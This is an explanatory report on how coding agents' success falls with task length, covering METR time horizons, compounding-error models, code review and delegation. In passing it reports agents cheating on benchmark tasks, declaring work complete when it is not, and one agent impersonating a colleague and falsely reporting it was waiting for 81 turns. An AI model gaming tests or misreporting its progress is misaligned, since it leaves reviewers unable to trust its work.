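# AI coding agents on larger tasks: falling reliability, limited human review, and how much to delegate

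## What reliability means for a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software by working through a task in many steps, with little or no help from a person. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. Earlier coding assistants completed the line or block a programmer was typing, whereas an agent takes a whole assignment, such as finding and fixing a bug, and returns a finished set of changes for someone to approve. Developers adopted these tools quickly. By February 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Agentic Much?* that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, showed traces of coding agents.

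### From instruction to pull request

A coding agent consists of a large language model, which on its own only turns text into more text, and a surrounding program called the harness. The harness sends the model the task description and a list of tools. The model's reply may contain tool calls, such as requests to open a file, change certain lines or run a command. The harness carries these out, in some set-ups only after the user gives permission. It then adds the results to the record of the work so far and sends the whole record back to the model. An agent told to add a feature and make the tests pass will typically search the existing code for the relevant files, edit until the program compiles, run the tests, and use the error messages to edit again.

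The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is complete, even if it isn't. According to Robbes and colleagues, some developers approve every action while the loop runs, and others work on something else while the harness accepts every action automatically.

An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that needs approval before it joins the shared code. Developers then inspect, refine and integrate it, according to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026). A reviewer reads the changed lines, looks at the test results, asks for corrections, and accepts or rejects the pull request as a whole. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) sorted reviewers' objections to agents' work: missing or wrong functions, failures to catch invalid input, names that break a project's conventions, and questionable design. Only 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted pull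 requests in that study had any review comments. People may have read the others and found nothing to say, but this is hardly evidence of close scrutiny.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces code review to 1976, when Michael Fagan set out a formal inspection process at IBM, with stages from planning and preparation to rework and follow-up. It could take up to 3% of a project's effort. In the lighter modern version, a colleague reads the change on a screen and leaves comments. Developers at large organisations still spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and those who submit changes often wait more than a day for a useful reply. Studies at Microsoft that Monperrus cites found that comments were mostly about style, small improvements and what the author had intended, and that reviewers seldom caught deep logic errors. Much of the benefit came from colleagues learning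 each other's code.

Human review was already slow and missed problems when people wrote all the code, and agents add more code to review. Some agents now review code too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) studied public projects in which one AI agent contributes the code and another comments on it.

### Three senses of "complex"

It is common to hear that agents fail on complex tasks. People who say this can mean quite different things.

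A "larger" task may mean a longer one, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives examples across the range. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, when the rules must be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

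They may instead mean the number of dependent steps, each of which can be right only if the earlier ones were. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, draws this distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Debugging a complicated system is different, because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Long tasks tend to have many dependent steps, but some don't. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), the METR researcher mentions a task that involves breaking a modified version of an old hashing algorithm. The task takes people a long time, but more because it needs expertise than because it requires a long chain of actions.

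The third sense is the lack of a clear specification or of quick feedback. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of what they call messiness, such as novelty or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, went further by including tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

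The length of a task doesn't always indicate how hard it is to check. Translating a large program into another language may take weeks, but it can come with thousands of tests that show immediately whether each part works. A request to "make the settings page less confusing" might take an afternoon, but nobody can say exactly when it is done.

### Why length became the usual measure

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it stops being useful once models have gone from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. Scores on one benchmark also cannot be compared with those on the next. The time a task takes a human gives a single, easily understood scale that runs from seconds to weeks. It also predicts results well, accounting for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success rates in the data of Kwa and colleagues.

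The alternatives to task length are harder to measure. Rein told AXRP that the number of actions would be a reasonable measure but probably harder to estimate. Messiness is subjective; one of his colleagues would call none of METR's tasks messy, because they all tell the agent what to do and are scored automatically. The share of people who fail a task depends on who tried it and why they gave up. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for any single step, and task length should reflect that difficulty.

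METR measures a task's length by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it from the same instructions the agent gets. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. If there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length. The results are noisy. In a March analysis of its own statistics, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

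Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

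### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the task's criterion. On a benchmark, the criterion is usually a set of automated tests. At work, it is often a reviewer's judgment, and the two can give different results.

The same agent with the same instructions may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, so a single attempt is weak evidence. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of tasks such as customer service, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k: the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. For one task with success probability θ, and attempts that do not influence each other, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives the formula:

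pass^k = θ^k

A task that goes right 90% of the time will go right five times running only 59% of the time.

Raising an agent's average success rate over a set of tasks to the power k gives the wrong figure for how often it succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, and the error can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of 500 real software problems. One agent, built on Mistral's Devstral-2 model, succeeded in 63.5% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the chance of five successes out of five would have been about 10%, but the measured figure was 49.1%. The gap arose because the agent solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. People who could tell in advance which kind of problem they had would know what to delegate, but usually they can't tell.

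The same agent solved 76.2% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but retrying only helps if a test or a person can identify the attempt that worked.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" to cover repeated success, robustness to changed conditions, safety, and predictability, which includes whether a model's confidence matches its results. The paper found that reliability in this broader sense improved only slightly over 24 months of model development, much less than capability did.

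### The time horizon

A time horizon joins success rate to task length. It is the task length at which a fitted curve gives an agent a stated probability of success, usually 50% or 80%. METR lets the agent attempt each task several times and then fits this curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here S(t) is the predicted success rate on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the steepness. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the success rate is one half, whatever the value of b. The horizon for any other probability p follows by rearranging:

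t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For 80%, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/b).

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about 12 hours. (Later models have longer ones.) A steepness of 0.6 then gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour 11 minutes, which is close to METR's own fit. The rest of that curve looks like this:

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
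| 1 hour | 82% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by about a third, with no sudden drop at the horizon. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% means cutting task length by nine tenths. Kwa and colleagues found a smaller gap in earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

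Estimates from the ends of the curve deserve little trust. The formula gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds, but METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, says that a proper estimate at that level would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of length, far more than it has. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by as much as 100%.

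### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Similarly, running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon.

A two-hour time horizon means success on about half of the two-hour tasks of the kind METR tests, not half of all two-hour work. Those tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and can be scored by a program. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, task length is based on the time a capable newcomer to the project would need. On a small set of METR's own pull requests, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A fix that takes a maintainer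 20 minutes could therefore count as anything from a 100-minute task to a six-hour one.

Whether an agent succeeds at a two-hour task often depends on the task rather than on chance. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest.

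METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was also rough, at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, not everything below the horizon is safe to delegate, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are hard to spot.

### How much at once?

Suppose a team has a twelve-hour job and an agent with the curve above. If they delegate the whole job, they get back one large pull request that is as likely to be wrong as right. If they split it into twelve one-hour tasks, and these behave like ordinary one-hour tasks, about ten will be right the first time, but someone has to read all twelve pull requests because nothing marks the two that are wrong. There is some evidence for splitting. Robbes and colleagues cite a study of 19 developers in which those who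 split their tasks did better than those who delegated them whole. The study is small, though, and it leaves open who will do all the reading in a firm where agents work around the clock and the number of experienced reviewers stays the same. It is therefore still unclear how much work a person should give an agent before checking what it has done.

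## The view that errors compound, so tasks should be short

Some people recommend giving agents only short tasks and checking the work after each one. Every step in a task is another chance to go wrong, and an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. An agent that rarely fails at small tasks may therefore fail at most large ones.

### The step model

Suppose an agent has a chance e of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake ruins the task. It succeeds over T steps only by getting all of them right:

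S(T) = (1 − e)^T

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes 77% of five-step tasks, 36% of 20-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even at 99% per step, the success rate drops below one half at 69 steps. The runs studied in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 30 steps on software and terminal tasks, and some reached 200.

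The formula favours short tasks only if someone checks the work between them. Four five-step tasks contain the same 20 steps as one long task, so the chance that all four go right the first time is still 36%. If someone checks each five-step piece and sends back the failures, the agent needs 1.3 attempts per piece on average, or about 26 steps in all. If the only check comes at the end, the agent needs an average of 2.8 attempts at the whole task, or about 56 steps, and the reviewer has to look for the fault in a much larger change each time.

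The step model assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, that all steps are equally hard, and that the agent never repairs anything. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula for illustration, state these simplifications, and compare them to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". None of the assumptions is quite true. For example, *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. If real tasks are like that, success depends largely on whether a task contains such a step, and cutting the task into smaller pieces won't remove it.

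### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count consistently, because one agent may do in a single command what another does in five. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in minutes instead. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. For an agent, this is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. Ord proposed that each agent's hazard rate is roughly constant.

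The formula follows from the step model. Let λ be the hazard rate per minute, and divide a task of t minutes into n equal stretches. Each stretch has a failure chance of about λt/n, so the success rate is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt). Now let h be the agent's 50% time horizon. Then exp(−λh) = 1/2, so λ = ln 2 / h, and substituting gives:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, h is also the agent's half-life. As with the decay of a radioactive atom, the agent's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already worked without failing. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at a two-day task, even if the second day's work is no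 harder than the first.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task for any required success rate p, which is h × log₂(1/p):

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the half-life | With a half-life of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 hour |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

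If this is right, an agent that can often do an hour's work is dependable only for very small tasks. Agents would also become reliable long after their first impressive successes. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, as they did in the data Ord used, agents' 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after their 50% horizon does, the 90% horizon after about two years and the 99% horizon after about four.

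Ord had some evidence for a constant failure rate. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and a constant rate would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise. Across six agents, Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number rather than two. He called for a formal statistical test and has since concluded that failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. *RoboVerify*, a November 2026 paper on robots that recover from failed actions, still cites a constant failure rate as a fact about software agents.

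People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, that implies 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data may combine people of very different ability. In the second case, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the more capable people, and the combined curve flattens even if each person has a constant hazard rate.

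### Two studies of the decline

Two studies from 2026 measured how success falls as tasks grow, one by human time and the other by number of steps.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, assembled 396 tasks, with 33 for each combination of four lengths and three kinds of work: software, web research and document processing. A short software task might be to fix a single bug, and a very long one to move a program from Python 2 to Python 3. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, the average success rates were:

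| Human time for the task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes (short) | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes (medium) | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours (long) | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more (very long) | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the step model predicts, but their data don't support this. They treat a long task as four times the length of a short one, so the predicted success rate for long tasks is the short-task rate to the fourth power. The predictions for the ten models average 46%, but the models achieved 50.5% on average, and eight of the ten beat their predictions. One exception is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and only 22.2% of long ones, below its prediction of 33%. Measured by human time, long tasks are at least six times as long as short ones, and using six instead of four would lower the predictions further. Between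 long and very long tasks, the average success rate rose slightly, whereas the step model predicts a continued fall.

They explain the supposed faster decline by saying that mistakes cluster, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. In the step model, though, the first mistake ruins the task, so later ones can't make the result worse. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs with no mistakes. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in half of its runs and gets 10% of steps wrong in the other half. Its average error rate is 5%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if it had a 5% chance of error at every step in every run. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) likewise notes that success can exceed the product of the step rates when failures cluster.

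The drop from 76% to about 50% is still large, but task length may not be the only cause. On software tasks, the average score for subtasks completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks. On document tasks, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes needed just four to eight tool calls, whereas software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25, so the number of steps may matter more than human time. The harness also stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, and long tasks are more likely to hit such limits. Models also varied widely around the average. The best three succeeded on about 80% of the very long tasks and the worst two on about 8%.

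Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8%, its rate on very long tasks, to 92.9%, its rate on short ones. But 92.9% is the chance that a single short piece succeeds. If a task consisted of four such pieces and nobody checked them along the way, all four would succeed only 74% of the time, which is lower than the 79.8% for the unsplit task.

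*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used artificial tasks, so the number of steps could be set exactly and a program could check the answers. Nine models had to update account balances, track the value of a variable, apply a series of edits to a short text, or follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Across 10,664 runs, the step model's curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task type.

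The chain task gave the most dramatic results. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps. At 16 steps, four of them never succeeded and the best succeeded a third of the time. The individual figures are noisy, since that best result came from a small model that had succeeded only 7% of the time at four steps. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

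Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects success rates of 0.42 for eight-step tasks, 0.30 for 30-step tasks and 0.24 for 100-step tasks. These rates are much higher than the average reliability would give, since 0.61^8 is about 0.02. Mittal doesn't explain the calculation, but probably applied the formula to each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. For example, if two combinations had reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.23, their average would be 0.61. Over eight steps, the first would succeed 92% of the time and the second almost never, for an average of 46%. Over 100 steps, the average would be 18%.

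If so, the projections describe a mix of nearly perfect and hopeless cases, and no single agent would follow that curve. They also fit real software work badly. Mittal projected the 0.30 for tasks as long as those in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, but Rahman and colleagues report that agents solved 75.6% of them in a single attempt.

### How one mistake leads to others

Besides the formula, the case for short tasks rests on evidence from failed runs. Researchers who read through these runs found that, most often, the agent had made an early mistake and built on it.

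Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on tasks in a computer terminal. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the decisive mistake typically came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. The most common cause, in 31% of failures, was an assumption that the agent hadn't checked. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The problem became apparent only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

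Mistakes also tend to follow one another. On software tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. In the step model, these rates are equal. Part of the gap may arise because some stretches of work are harder than others, so mistakes cluster without one causing the next.

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues gets around this problem. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They then altered the record of the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, so seeing earlier mistakes did cause new ones. However, Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer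 was wrong. Current coding agents generally use models that reason this way, so imitation of their own errors is probably a smaller problem for them than unchecked assumptions.

A second explanation is that as the record of the work grows, important details may drop out of it or get lost among everything else. Zhao and colleagues attributed 15% of the failures they studied to forgetting or ignoring a stated requirement. Losing information seems to do more harm than having too much of it. When Mittal shortened the record that models could see, their success fell faster as the number of steps grew. Sinha and colleagues found that very large models were almost perfectly accurate at the hundredth turn if the record contained no errors.

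In their second harness, Khanal and colleagues let agents save notes, which then appeared on every turn. On the longer tasks, six of the ten models did worse with this harness and none did meaningfully better.

Agents can also drift away from the goal. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, using 22 models and 108 tasks. The successful runs shared a set of tool calls. Failed runs followed this common path about as closely as successful runs did for the first half, then strayed from it. Each call off the path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. This gradual drift is hard to reconcile with the early decisive mistakes that Zhao and colleagues describe, although an agent can hold a false belief for some time before its actions look unusual.

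Wang and colleagues describe an agent that strayed far from its task, which was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

### When agents repair their mistakes

Coding agents can notice and fix their errors, as programmers routinely do. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the agent made and recovered from at least one mistake in 71% of successful runs. The assumption that any mistake ruins the task is therefore wrong for coding.

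If an agent repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, the step model becomes roughly:

S(T) = (1 − e(1 − c))^T

If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors, the chance of a fatal error is 1% per step. The agent then completes 82% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if it repaired none of its errors. Success still falls exponentially with task length, but the half-life (the length at which the agent succeeds half the time) is about five times longer.

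Wang and colleagues use a slightly more detailed model, in which the work is sound, contains a mistake the agent can still fix, or is unfixable. In their illustration, sound work has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step, and work with a fixable mistake has a 5% chance of becoming unfixable. Without repair, only about 10% of runs are still sound or fixable after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of fixing an existing mistake at each step, about 60% are.

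Repair depends on a check that can tell good work from bad. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, gives a formula for imperfect checks. Suppose a step succeeds with probability p, the check gives the right verdict with probability α, and the agent gets up to k attempts. The chance that the check rejects an attempt is r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α, and the step ends in a genuine success that the check accepts with probability:

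p* = pα × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

For an agent that gets 95% of steps right and has two attempts at each, this gives:

| Check after each step | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Always right | 99.75% | 95% |
| Right 90% of the time | 97.5% | 60% |
| Right half the time | 71% | 0.1% |

For tasks of this length, a good check nearly eliminates the problem of compounding errors, but a check no better than chance makes results much worse because it rejects correct work.

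Mistakes are easier to recover from in software because tests and error messages can reveal them. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered from a first mistake in only 30.5% of runs across all the kinds of work they studied. On software problems, agents failed to spot the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message revealed it. On terminal tasks, which gave less useful feedback, they usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. When nothing had visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in about one run in seven.

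Defenders of short tasks can fairly answer that much of this repair depends on the tests rather than the agent. Where no test covers a requirement, c is likely to be low and the original step model more accurate. Retrying also has limits. *Grounded Scaling* points out that a fixed number of retries leaves fewer for each step as the task gets longer. The formula for imperfect checks also treats attempts as independent, but an agent that has misunderstood the problem may well misunderstand it again. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of the remaining steps fixing the wrong thing.

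Agents often had the information they needed to notice an error. In that study, signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. They found that evidence contradicting the mistake had appeared before the run failed in 72% of them, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person checking the work at that point might have acted on it, which is a better reason to keep tasks short than the formula is.

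## The view that the limit is receding fast

Some researchers accept that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but think the length of task agents can handle is growing so quickly that any fixed limit soon goes out of date. This could happen even if errors compound. In the step model, raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues' main argument is that an improvement too small to notice on short tasks can multiply the length of task an agent can finish.

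### How METR measures the trend

Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons. For each new model, METR's staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task in the main set, roughly a thousand runs in total, with limits on time and on how much text it can use. Software and staff search the runs for cheating, reviewers rescore runs where necessary, and METR fits the curve that gives the model's horizon. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

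To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential:

h(d) = h₀ × 2^(d/D)

Here h₀ is the horizon at some starting date, d is the time since then, and D is the doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour six years later. That 1,800-fold increase is nearly eleven doublings, or one every 6.7 months.

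METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted the March 2025 data much better. METR decided against an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. This is a sensible reason not to guess where growth will level off, but it isn't evidence that growth will never do so. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four reasonable models that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

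### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, left the long-run figure almost unchanged but found faster growth in recent years. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added a second set with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, they found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

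| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. For the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. For models released since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new ones 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

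The November figure of about 110 days is between the January estimates for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so it shows that fast growth continued through 2026, not that it sped up again.

Epoch AI, a research group, independently found that progress has accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these fields a program can check the answer, which suits reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Epoch AI warns that abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way. This matters for coding agents because only some of what developers want from them is easy to test.

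Reinforcement learning is also a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Companies can expand a small part of their budget quickly, but once that part is large, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The November figure is again tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't started by then.

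### Cotra's forecasts

The pace has surprised people who study it professionally. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits forecasts she published on 14 January. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who has since joined METR, allowed for faster recent growth. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

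The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Half of the growth expected for the year had happened within weeks, and Cotra wrote in March that her forecasts "already feel much too conservative". She now guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on the sort of software tasks METR uses.

Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the individual results. Of METR's 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), and converted a large game to run on a different system. These projects would take a person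 weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but she thought they showed a horizon of more than a hundred hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications.

The November result falls between her two forecasts. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, it is well above the median of her January forecast, which was based on the long-run trend, and at the top of her stated range. But it is far below 100 hours, so with a few weeks of the year left, progress had fallen short of the forecast she made just after a surprisingly good result. The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of tasks differ.

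### The gap between 50% and 80%

Few people would hand over important work at even odds. The 80% horizon is closer to what a developer needs, and it is much shorter:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
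| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | about 17 hours | about 3 hours | 6 |

These are all METR's estimates. The first three come from its original tasks and the last two from the larger set. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) gives those for o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for Mythos Preview come from a secondary summary, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and are the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the larger set.

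If both horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same and the 80% horizon reaches any given length later, by this amount:

delay = D × log₂(ratio)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon if the ratio between them is six, and about a year after if it is ten. At those ratios, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about four to seven hours. METR says the two trends have been very similar and expects similar trends at higher success rates.

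On this view, the length of task that agents can do dependably grows quickly but stays several times shorter than the headline 50% figure. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks and 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. After a year of tenfold growth, those lengths are 400 hours and 40 hours. The agent can now do a week's work four times out of five, but the gap between the two lengths has grown from 36 hours to 360. Someone who always delegates the longest task the agent has a fair chance of finishing will see the same share of tasks fail as before, and each failure will involve ten times as much work.

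The ratios in the table vary widely, though. In the year between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 13-fold and the 80% horizon only 3.5-fold. The 80% horizon therefore doubled every 6.6 months, so for anyone who needed 80% success, progress that year looked more like the old trend than the new one. If the Mythos Preview figures are right, that model closed part of the gap.

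Some of this movement may come from the shape of the curve rather than the agents. METR explained in its January note that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't change at the top without changing at the bottom. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the agent does no worse on short tasks. METR called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check", which is a reason not to base a delegation policy on its exact value.

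The 80% figures have fallen short of at least one forecast. The scenario *AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential curve that, as a commenter on tdo's post pointed out, reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against that curve. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was still at about 70 minutes.

### How wrong the horizons could be

METR has little good data on very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its analysis of task lengths on the 96 tasks in the set whose lengths come from timed attempts by skilled professionals.

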